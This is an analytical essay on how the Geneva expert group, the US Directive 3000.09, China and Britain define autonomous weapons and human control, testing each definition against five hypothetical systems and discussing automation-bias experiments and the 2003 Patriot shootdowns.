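Several delegations disliked "functionally integrated". The United States proposed wording about components "whose integrated functions" enable the system to act. Russia wanted to be sure that the text covered systems whose sensors, command posts and weapons are separate units. France read the text as covering components in different places. The group settled on "operating together", which the chair said had the same meaning as the old phrase but avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

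Sari doubts this in the EJIL: Talk! analysis. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The phrase "functionally integrated" excluded the station because the weapon did not need it, but "operating together" might include it. Because the test is capability, sensors and analysis software could count merely because they might contribute to an attack. States might then have to subject them to the legal reviews that apply to new weapons. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether the group intended it.

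The looser phrase is useful for System E. The developer of the language-model agent could correctly say that its program engages no targets, and the drone manufacturer could correctly say that its drones select none. But paragraph 25 applies to the combination, and together the agent and the drones perform all three functions.

### A column of tanks, or tanks in general

The exclusion for a "specific group of targets" determines whether the description covers System B. Türkiye would discuss changes to the paragraph only if this exclusion was kept in full. The ICRC was concerned that someone might read "group" as a whole category, such as tanks in general. It proposed "group of specific targets" instead, so that each object in the group would have to be specific.

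Pakistan explained that soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics. If a group described this way counts as specific, the exclusion cancels the sentence before it, and the characterization "captures very little". Pakistan's main example was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time, which is System B. Pakistan would have preferred to drop "group" and exclude only cases where people choose the specific target or targets.

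Russia rejected the ICRC's word order, and the United States considered the extra "specific" redundant but accepted it. The chair kept "specific group of targets" and addressed the objection orally by recording the distinction between a particular formation and a class of targets. The same distinction separates System C from System B.

Without this understanding the definition might have covered almost no weapons, but a party can still exploit it. Suppose an officer sees a column of twelve tanks on a video feed at noon. Half an hour later the crew loads System B with the target class "tank" and the 50 square kilometres the column could have reached, then launches it against the column. The officer has identified a particular formation, so the attack arguably falls outside paragraph 25. Yet the munition cannot distinguish those twelve tanks from any others and will dive on whatever fits the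 profile. Its settings and behaviour would be the same if nobody had seen a column, so an outsider could tell the two cases apart only by knowing what the officer had seen and intended.

The exclusion also fits awkwardly with the rest of the paragraph, because coverage depends on what a system can do, while the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. The same munition could therefore be covered in one attack and excluded in the next. That is tolerable in a rule about using weapons, but it causes trouble in a rule about designing or testing them, because engineers must know whether the rule applies before any crew has chosen a target. The better reading is probably that a munition able to pick its target from a class is covered at the design stage, whatever its crews do later, but the negotiators did not settle the question.

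No delegation contested the chair's understandings when the chair invited comments, though Türkiye then stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and open to future revision. If states turn the text into a treaty, a court could consult the negotiating record, but it would normally start with the words of the treaty. Treaty negotiations have not begun, and any later negotiators will be free to reopen the paragraph. The December draft left open only the possible exclusion of certain systems, but the version under discussion in August also mentioned inclusion, so negotiators could widen or narrow what the paragraph covers.

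### Definitions that almost nothing meets

China submitted a working paper to the expert group in 2022 that divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It favours prohibiting the unacceptable kind, which has five characteristics:

- it carries enough of a lethal charge to kill;
- it operates without human intervention or control during the entire task;
- nobody can terminate its operation once it has started;
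- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Readers generally understand the list to require all five conditions, so a weapon that fails any one of them falls outside the ban. Suppose that half of all candidate weapons met each condition, and that the conditions were independent. Only about 3 in 100 would then meet all five (0.5 to the fifth power). The real share is probably far smaller, because few commanders want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks anything it encounters. A maker could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, even if its operators lacked the time or information to use it well.

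The fourth condition makes the proposal weaker still. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is indiscriminate, and IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons. So a ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics would forbid hardly anything that is now lawful. It might still have some value as a clear public commitment. China's paper does not present the list as exhaustive, but adding conditions would narrow the ban further, because a weapon would have to meet all of them.

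China's definitions of acceptable and unacceptable weapons leave a gap between them. Acceptable weapons must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. System C has no link for its last 72 seconds, so nobody can suspend its attack then, and the drone does not look acceptable. It isn't unacceptable either, because it attacks one chosen vehicle and does not learn.

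Britain's former definition set a different kind of threshold, based on what a system could understand. Military doctrine from 2011, which the Ministry of Defence largely repeated in 2017, described an autonomous system as capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". The system could use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The 2017 publication added that fully autonomous weapons of this kind did not exist and were unlikely in the near future. Ministers could therefore promise not to develop them without giving up any weapon they had or planned. The promise did not cover System B, which compares sensor readings with a profile and does not understand intent.

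In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised the government's definition as clearly out of step with those of most other governments. The government declined to change it at the time, but Britain has since joined the consensus on paragraph 25, which does not use understanding as a criterion.

In 2017 the old wording described an imaginary machine and excluded every real weapon. It could now cover System E, whose language model reads a plan in ordinary prose, follows incoming reports and chooses among actions that serve the plan. People may dispute whether the model "understands" the commander's intent, but the wording fits System E better than it fits any of the other test systems, and it still leaves out the loitering munition. The reach of definitions based on human-like abilities therefore changes with the technology and with opinions about what machines understand.

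### The American definition and its neighbour

*So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common definition to Directive 3000.09. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unlike paragraph 25, this definition does not mention identification or loss of life. It also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so both System A and System B qualify.

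The narrowing comes from a neighbouring category, the semi-autonomous weapon. In the passage that Sari quotes, such a weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The end of this definition closely resembles the exclusion in paragraph 25 and allows the same argument about the column of tanks. The word "intended" adds another weakness, because it refers to the department's purpose, while the Geneva wording refers to capability.

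Some homing missiles also count as semi-autonomous. A crew might detect a distant enemy frigate and fire a missile towards it. The missile switches on its seeker near the frigate's expected position and homes in on the ship it finds. The directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the probability that the chosen frigate is the only target within the seeker's view. The missile's classification therefore depends partly on how crews use it.

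System C counts as semi-autonomous because its operator picks the vehicle. For semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, the directive adds that if the link fails, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. System C's drone may then fly on to the vehicle its operator marked, but it may not switch to a better target.

### Who must approve a weapon, and which weapons skip the approval

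Directive 3000.09 bans no weapon outright, but it requires a senior review for some weapons on top of the Pentagon's ordinary process for developing and buying arms. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines. It excludes mines even though the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists them among existing weapons with autonomous functions.

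For the weapons that remain, three officials must approve a project before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, whether the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" and whether the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. A weapon that cannot do so should stop or ask its operator for further input. The project must also have a testing plan, and lawyers make a preliminary assessment.

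The second approval comes before the armed forces field the weapon. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research as an approver. By then, the developers must have test results, and the military must have training and procedures ready. A modified weapon may need a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those of the approved version.

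Four classes skip this senior review under the 2023 text:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are designed to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel;
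- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

System A fits the second class, since its crew supervises it, the ship is crewed and the missile is materiel. There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because armed forces have used such guns for decades, the targets are usually unmistakable, and waiting for a person could get the crew killed. But "materiel" also covers equipment with people inside, such as an aircraft with a pilot or a speedboat with six people on board.

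The exemptions could let the department field the same weapon with quite different degrees of autonomy without a senior review. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them. If a marine has to decide on every shot and the gun has no autonomous mode, it falls under the semi-autonomous exemption. If it fires by itself under supervision to protect a staffed base, the defensive exemption probably applies. If it is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, the exemption for defending such vehicles could apply.

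System B cannot avoid the approvals as easily, because it searches for targets in enemy territory. It needs both approvals unless the Pentagon classifies it as semi-autonomous or waives the review. In cases of "urgent military need", the officials responsible for the review can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver, which can lift the senior-review requirements but not the legal review. The directive gives no detailed test of urgency. During a war, commanders can probably present almost any useful weapon as urgent, and the department that wants the weapon also decides whether to grant the waiver.

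### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012 and had to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years. Otherwise, it would lapse ten years after it was issued. The Pentagon made limited changes in 2017 and issued the present text on 25 January 2023.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt | Exempt only if they have no autonomous mode |
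| Supervised defence | Staffed bases and crewed platforms; may not select humans as targets | Same places, materiel targets only; also deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Military member of the review | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Ground for a waiver | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Advice to reviewers | No standing group | A working group on autonomous weapons |

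The new text also requires consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI, and it changes "human operator" to "operator". Sari notes that the definitions describe an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so a machine cannot count as one, as some readers had worried it might.

The revision tightened one exemption and widened another. A weapon with a hidden or optional autonomous mode no longer counts as semi-autonomous, which brings the American test closer to the Geneva focus on capability. But armed forces can now give many uncrewed ships and vehicles automatic defences without a senior review. This exemption will cover more weapons as uncrewed fleets grow, even if its wording stays the same.

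The directive's 2023 text appears to have stayed in place during 2026. The Lieber Institute described it in May as the foundation of the US approach, JURIST quoted its definition as current doctrine in July, and Sari cited it in August. Since late 2023, a statute has required the secretary of defense to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days about any change to the directive.

Much less is known about the procedure's effects. In November 2023 the Associated Press asked whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, and a spokeswoman would not say. Congress later required periodic reports to its defence committees, until 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and which have received waivers. The reports give some legislators a way to check but do little for anyone else. A lack of publicly known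 approvals could mean that officials have stopped risky projects, that developers have designed weapons to fit the exemptions, or that the approvals are secret.

### The five systems under each definition

The table shows how the five systems fare if System B's crew chooses only a class of vehicle, System C has no mode for choosing its own targets, and System E's plan describes kinds of target without naming each target.

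| System | Expert group, 2026 | US Directive 3000.09 | China's "unacceptable" weapons | Former UK definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ship's gun | Covered if it can kill, for example by hitting a piloted aircraft | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Not covered: the crew can switch it off | Not covered: it matches speed and course |
| B. Loitering munition | Covered | Autonomous; needs senior review or a waiver | Not covered: it attacks one class and does not learn | Not covered: it matches a profile |
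| C. Drone without a link | Not covered: the operator chose the vehicle | Semi-autonomous and exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
| D. Target list | Not covered: an officer approves each name | Outside the directive, or exempt as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Not covered: it has no lethal charge | Not covered: it proposes and does not act |
| E. Assigning agent | Probably covered, together with its drones | Probably autonomous; needs senior review or a waiver | Not covered if the commander can stop it | Arguably covered |

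If the commander's plan for System E listed twenty particular vehicles, the first two results could change, because a person would have chosen the specific targets. The agent would decide only which drone attacks which vehicle, and when. A plan to attack "enemy artillery in this district" leaves the agent to choose the specific targets as well.

No definition in the table covers System D, although it may affect more people than any of the other systems. In half an hour, System B can destroy one vehicle, while an officer using System D approves about 90 people for attack. The definitions exclude System D because they cover only machines that apply force, or at least act, without a person in between. SIPRI concluded that an earlier version of the Geneva text would not cover AI decision-support systems, and the adopted version still requires the system to engage a target. Sari draws the same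 boundary because at least one human decision separates such software from the use of force, but recognises that automation can reduce that decision to mere confirmation.

One reason for the boundary is that commanders also use maps, radar displays and databases to find targets, so a definition that covered all software that influences attacks would be hard to apply. Another is that many duties written for weapons, such as self-destruction at the end of a flight, would make little sense for a database or target list. IHL also still applies to the officer who approves a name on the list and to everyone who carries out the strike.

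Those arguments are a better case for regulating decision support separately than for leaving it unregulated. If a treaty regulates only autonomous weapons, an armed force under pressure to attack faster can automate nearly everything before an officer's final click and still comply fully, without stretching the definition.

The Geneva text might still cover a variant of System D in which the target list goes directly to armed drones and a commander can turn off the officer's approval step. On the chair's reading, the software and the drones would then be components operating together, and capable of killing without intervention, even while the officer was still approving every name. To show that its system was outside the description, an armed force would have to build in the approval step so that nobody could easily remove it. An inspector could check that from the design, but the design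 would not show what the officer considers in those 20 seconds.

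## "Meaningful control", "appropriate judgment" and other core phrases

An approval step that nobody can remove from System D guarantees only that an officer clicks to approve. How much the officer must know, consider or be able to change depends on the requirement's core phrase. Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control", the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain speaks of "involvement", and the expert group in Geneva settled on "control and human judgement". The phrases differ in what a person must control, when, and how much control is enough.

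### "Meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36, a British disarmament group, thought this promise was too vague. In *Killer Robots* (2013) it asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase had no agreed definition, and the group offered it as a placeholder for states to define.

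*Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published by Article 36 later that year, set out initial requirements for human control. People planning an attack would need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a system had proposed a particular object. An operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people responsible would have to answer for the outcome. System D meets the positive-action requirement but probably fails the information requirement, unless 20 seconds is long enough to understand why the software proposed a name.

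In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), the group conceded that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" could replace "meaningful" but would leave the same question open. It still preferred "meaningful", partly because the word does not tie the amount of control to the context and suggests more than an administrative step.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, wanted a definition that weapons already in wide use could meet. Their definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. It also requires design, testing and training that give operators effective control over the weapon's use.

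In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from two extremes that hardly anyone accepts. One is a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and the other is a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is happening. To avoid both, Roff and Moyes ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, accountability, and timely human action with a capacity to intervene.

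These accounts differ over the capacity to intervene. System C's operator picks one vehicle on a video feed, which probably satisfies Horowitz and Scharre's account. It is doubtful that the drone satisfies Roff and Moyes's, because nobody can intervene in the last 72 seconds.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases control on two conditions rather than on buttons and data links. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, including moral reasons (tracking), and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it (tracing). If a bus parks beside the target, System B's crew has a reason not to strike. A munition that dives anyway fails the tracking condition, but one that detected the bus and turned away might meet it even without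 a data link to the crew.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) did without a single threshold. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* uses a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. a person selects the target and starts the attack;
2. software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them;
3. software selects the target and a person must approve it;
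4. software selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack;
5. software selects and attacks without any person taking part.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for all weapons, and anything with less human control would need an internationally agreed exception. System A could expect one, since defence against incoming missiles is the obvious case, but Systems B and E would struggle to get one. System D reaches only level 3 because its officer accepts or rejects one name at a time. Extending the model to decision support would therefore cover System D, which the definitions in Geneva and Washington do not.

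This model is attractive mainly because an armed force that wants less control has to convince other states, whereas under an "appropriate" standard it only has to convince itself. For the same reason, states that prefer to decide for themselves would be unlikely to accept the default.

### The American case for "judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A designer would breach this by building a weapon whose software determined where and for how long it hunted, or one too opaque for a commander to know what launching it meant. The directive does not require anyone to steer, watch or recall the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, it calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control. System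 B can comply if its crew understands it and sets the class of vehicle, the area and the time. A separate sentence requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war.

In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, the United States argued that control and judgment can exist without each other. An operator who commands every function of a weapon but reflexively approves whatever it recommends has a lot of control but exercises hardly any judgment. Machines can also serve human intentions by taking control away from people, as when a system takes over an aircraft whose pilot is about to fly into the ground.

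This describes System D's officer well, but it supports requiring judgment in addition to control. If a clause requires only judgment, System B's crew can comply by assessing the area carefully at launch, even though they can do nothing if a bus arrives ten minutes later.

The Lieber Institute analysis reports other American objections. No single threshold fits every weapon, since a counter-drone system under heavy threat may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. Fixed standards might put forces at a disadvantage against adversaries who ignore them, and too much attention to technical control could obscure commanders' responsibility. The analysis also takes the American standard to mean that people can understand, intervene in and override a weapon when necessary. That reading seems generous, because under the directive a drone like System C is expected to fly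 on to its chosen target after losing its link, when nobody can override it.

In March 2026, the United States offered the alternative "good faith human judgement and care", which drops even the directive's demand on designers. Reviewers applying the directive check whether a weapon leaves its commander something to decide. A sincere and careful commander could meet a good-faith test while using a weapon that nobody can restrain, and an outsider checking compliance would have to establish what the commander believed.

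### British "involvement" and nuclear launches

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". "Meaningful" suggests a minimum, while "context-appropriate" means that how much is enough depends on the circumstances. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control" or "judgment". An engineer who tests a weapon, a lawyer who reviews it and an officer who launches it are all involved, though perhaps none of them can affect whether it hits a particular vehicle. All five test systems involve people, so the policy forbids a system only if its human involvement is not "meaningful".

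The United States does accept the word "control" for nuclear weapons. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in promising to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed, in shorter wording, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" extends the 2022 requirement to steps that come before the decision itself. Suppose software filters satellite data and warns a president, who has minutes to respond, that missiles are on their way. The president's decision satisfies the shorter wording, but the 2022 wording would also require people to control the step that produced the warning. A clause about conventional weapons could deal with System D in the same way if it covered the software's proposals as well as the officer's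 click. Washington can probably accept "control" for nuclear weapons because launch decisions are rare and only a handful of people make them.

### How the word order changed in Geneva

The expert group's phrase changed three times in under two years.

| Draft | Core phrase | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement" | A ban on using weapons that operate without it |
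| December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | No such ban |
| July 2026 | "Human judgement and control" | A statement that this need not mean constant direct control |
| Chair's proposal, 1 September 2026 | "Control and human judgement" | A statement that people may exercise control directly or indirectly |

Digital Watch lists a ban on using weapons without human control among the contents of the 2024 draft. Removing that ban probably weakened the text more than any rearrangement of the nouns. Under the ban, a state that used a weapon without human control would have breached a prohibition, whereas the December draft from the GGE on LAWS says only that such control "is needed".

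Even so, delegations spent much of 1 September 2026 on the rearrangement. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair's proposal said that upholding compliance with the law required "control and human judgment". People would exercise this control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with international humanitarian law, based on its anticipated effects.

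Israel welcomed the new order. It argued that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, encourages readers to expect ongoing control over a system's operation, when people might instead exercise judgment through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain supported the change for a different reason. It sees human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that lawful conduct may require. In its view, people must make the judgments that the law demands, and control measures put those judgments into effect.

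The rearrangement also affects the grammar, because "human" naturally describes both nouns in "human judgement and control" but may describe only "judgement" in "control and human judgement". Pakistan warned that this invites the reading that "a machine could control itself". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, strongly recommended linking "human" to both words. Greece also preferred the old order, but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

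The worry about machines controlling themselves was plausible. Finland told the meeting that a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack at any point, even when direct human control no longer could. This feature might well save lives, but if it counts as control, a manufacturer could meet part of the requirement by improving the software.

Several delegations felt they had already conceded enough. Belgium recalled that many had started from "meaningful human control", and Norway called "human judgment and control" a major concession in itself. Sri Lanka wanted judgment to come first because criminal liability depends on what a person intended and knew.

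The second sentence of the proposal was more contentious than the word order. Bangladesh did not want "directly or indirectly" to make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". Pakistan objected to "provided they determine" because a state could satisfy the whole paragraph by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply, regardless of how well it could constrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

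Israel objected to the same clause from the opposite position. It feared that readwould take the clause to require a human determination for each specific use, and proposed saying only that the use must comply with IHL. Canada, by contrast, could accept the new word order only if this part of the paragraph stayed, because it reflects the human role in deciding how much control is necessary.

Ireland proposed alternative wording that would require people to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore thought this implied constant human control, which would contradict autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway read the Irish text more narrowly, as meaning that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to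 apply its outcome to the weapon at that moment.

The choice between these sentences could decide whether System B complies. Under the chair's proposal, its crew could comply by concluding at launch that the attack would be lawful. On Norway's reading of the Irish text, a crew without a recall link would be in breach if a bus appeared and the law required the crew to reconsider. System A might comply even with the Irish text, despite Singapore's example, because its crew can switch off the automatic mode if an airliner approaches.

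The American position had moved since March, when the delegation refused the term "human control". By Pakistan's account, the United States proposed on the morning of 1 September that people should use direct or indirect control to put their judgments into effect, and it counted steps taken before the weapon's use as part of that control. Pakistan welcomed the proposal but doubted that it went far enough if it required only care and diligence. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, which it defined as "an ability to act", so a commander might be diligent and still lack that ability.

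The American wording was stricter on one point. The US delegation objected that the word "can" in a proposed measure was too weak, because being able to limit a weapon's effects does not satisfy IHL unless humans actually limit them as the law requires. The United States wanted humans to exercise control, and Pakistan wanted them to have the means to do so. A clause needs both requirements, because humans could otherwise have the means of control and not use them, or be required to exercise control without having the means.

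On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and left its paragraphs on the human role for informal consultations that evening. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, the chair had also deleted an earlier paragraph, so the paragraph on control and judgment changed from 36 to 35. Statements from earlier in the week therefore use the old numbering.

The new word order remained at adoption. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment" that day. The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the report requires both to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and specifies how people exercise them. The transcript of that meeting gives the requirement as "controlling human judgment", which is almost certainly a mishearing, since speech-recognition software produces these transcripts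 and they are not official records. The exact wording is in the adopted report.

### The weapon or its effects

The ICRC told the meeting on 1 September that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that humans must control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". It derives this requirement from existing rules under which users must anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

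Whether System C or System D does better depends on which of these a clause requires. System C's operator has no control over the drone for its last two kilometres, but has seen the vehicle and its surroundings and can estimate the effects fairly well. System D's officer has complete control in the sense that nothing happens without a click, but after reviewing a name for 20 seconds, the officer may have little idea who else is in the building.

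System B's result depends on where its crew uses it. The crew can probably anticipate what the munition will hit in 50 square kilometres of empty desert, but probably not in an equal area of farmland with roads and villages. Asking whether the crew could anticipate the effects fits the purpose of the law better than asking whether the munition has a recall button, but the answer is harder to verify. An inspector can test a button at the factory, but to check what a crew could anticipate, the inspector needs to know what information it had at launch.

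For System E, the commander would have to anticipate the effects of assignments that depend on reports nobody has received yet. This is feasible if the plan lists particular vehicles, but much harder if it names only a kind of target and runs for days.

### The moment of attack or the life cycle

A clause can require human judgment close to each strike, or it can count what people did during design, testing and planning. Britain warned on 1 September that focusing too narrowly on a single point in the life cycle would miss important forms of governance. This is reasonable, because if System B's sensors confuse buses with military trucks, its engineers are better placed to correct the problem than a crew with half an hour of flight time left. The ICRC paper of August 2026 likewise describes testing and reliability requirements as essential to meaningful human control.

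The ICRC, however, wants these requirements in addition to restrictions on use. Control "across the life cycle" can mean control at every stage, which is stricter than control only at the moment of attack. It can also mean control at at least one stage, which is hardly a restriction, because people design and test every weapon. Israel's list of design, operating limits, planning and activation tends towards the permissive meaning. Norway also wanted to mention different stages of the life cycle, but added that people must still be able to reassess when circumstances change.

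The table takes the permissive meaning for its last column.

| System | Control of the weapon | Control of its effects | Judgment close to each strike | Judgment at some stage of the life cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ship's gun | Yes: the crew can stop it | Yes, over an empty sea | No: too little time | Yes |
| B. Loitering munition | Only with a working recall link | Depends on the area | No | Yes |
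| C. Drone without a link | Not in the last 72 seconds | Largely | Yes: the operator picks the vehicle | Yes |
| D. Target list | Yes: nothing happens without the officer | Doubtful in 20 seconds | Formally | Yes |
| E. Assigning agent | Only if the commander can stop the agent and its drones | Doubtful under a general plan | No | Yes |

### Adjectives that set a floor and adjectives that follow context

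"Meaningful" implies a minimum amount of control that applies wherever the attack happens. "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate" let that minimum vary. Suppose System D's officer would need five minutes to examine the evidence for each name. Checking 180 names would then take 15 hours, instead of one hour at 20 seconds each. If five minutes is the minimum everywhere, the armed force has to approve fewer names or find more officers. If the minimum depends on context, the force can cite the pace of the fighting to argue that 20 seconds is appropriate.

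On 1 September, Sri Lanka warned that militaries could invoke "operational context" to lower the threshold. Context can also raise it, since the same munition needs closer supervision over a market than over open sea. But the armed force itself describes the context, and it benefits from a lower threshold.

*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) argues that, at a minimum, no interpretation of the phrase should undercut existing humanitarian law. This protects civilians from a perverse reading but adds no new legal duty, and campaigners chose "meaningful" because they wanted more than existing law requires.

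The chair's proposal of 1 September put no adjective before "control" to indicate how much was required. Another paragraph listed factors to consider, including the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Even without an adjective, a requirement for "control" rules out a weapon over which nobody has any influence. But the word alone does not suggest that a small amount of control might be too little, so the surrounding text has to supply that idea.

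### Are the phrases equally vague?

Sceptics can fairly object that none of these phrases specifies how long an officer should look at a name or how large an area a crew should search. Ukraine told the September meeting that leaving control and judgment without full definitions could be a deliberate strategy, but that states should understand the implications if they adopt it.

Negotiators spent one of their last days on the order of two nouns, however, which suggests that the phrases are not interchangeable. The order changed what the next sentence had to contain. While "human" came first, the text mainly needed to reassure states that control did not have to be constant. Once "control" came first, Greece relied on the next sentence to specify that the control had to be human. Norway would consider the change only if the whole package kept the essence of human control.

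Delegations also defend phrases that their governments have used for years, so a dispute over wording does not prove that the phrases differ in practice. A state's preferred term does not show how strict a text it wants. China, for example, called human control a core element of the paragraph, then objected to limits on duration and geographical scope as too restrictive.

In Hart's terms, all of these phrases have a large penumbra of unclear cases, but they differ in their core of clear ones, and the test systems are the better evidence of this. A duty to keep direct control of the weapon until impact plainly forbids System C's last 72 seconds, while "appropriate levels of human judgment" permits them. A duty to control effects casts serious doubt on System D's 20-second approvals, which a duty of mere "involvement" would allow.

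## What a person's approval adds in practice

Requiring a person to approve each attack avoids any argument over words like "meaningful" and "appropriate", and software can log every approval. But System D's officer can meet this requirement without deciding anything.

Such an approval might add little. Suppose, for illustration, that the software is wrong about one in ten of the 180 names the officer reviews in an hour, which makes 18 errors. If the officer catches a tenth of them, about 2 are stopped and about 16 are approved. Even if the officer approves every correct name, errors fall only from 10 per cent of the software's list to 9.1 per cent of the approved list.

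With five minutes per name, the officer would approve at most 12 names an hour, about one of them wrongly, even without checking better. Most of that improvement comes from attacking fewer people. If the armed force assigns 15 officers to keep up the old pace, the extra time helps only if they use it to catch more errors. If they catch half, 9 errors an hour get through instead of 16.

### Experiments with cadets and civilians

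Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or younger from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their own.

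The main results come from the easier images, which participants could check against a guide. When the AI contradicted them, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. If System D's officer did as well as the cadets, fewer than 2 of the 18 errors would get through each hour.

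The officer may not do so well. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and the image showed them what they needed to know. System D's officer sees the software's proposal first and may have little other information. The cadets also had only a little course credit at stake.

Cadets changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials, against 4.6 per cent for one still in testing). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which would be sensible outside the laboratory. But in the experiment the accuracy of the advice did not depend on the description, so cadets could not use the description to judge whether a particular recommendation was right. Similarly, an officer cannot judge whether an individual name is right from knowing that System D passed its tests.

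Evidence on automation bias from other fields is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work, which is mildly encouraging about trained officers. But Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make System D's officer less attentive. If the software's error rate fell to 2 per cent and the officer stopped checking altogether, about 4 errors an hour would get through, which is far fewer than 16, but the officer's approval would not have caught any errors.

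### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had also misclassified that jet as a missile.

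A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so a clause requiring approval would not have prevented it. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, three times as long as System D's officer has for each name. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The crew also had very little to check the classification against, because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which limited their picture of the airspace, and the Tornado's identification transponder was not working.

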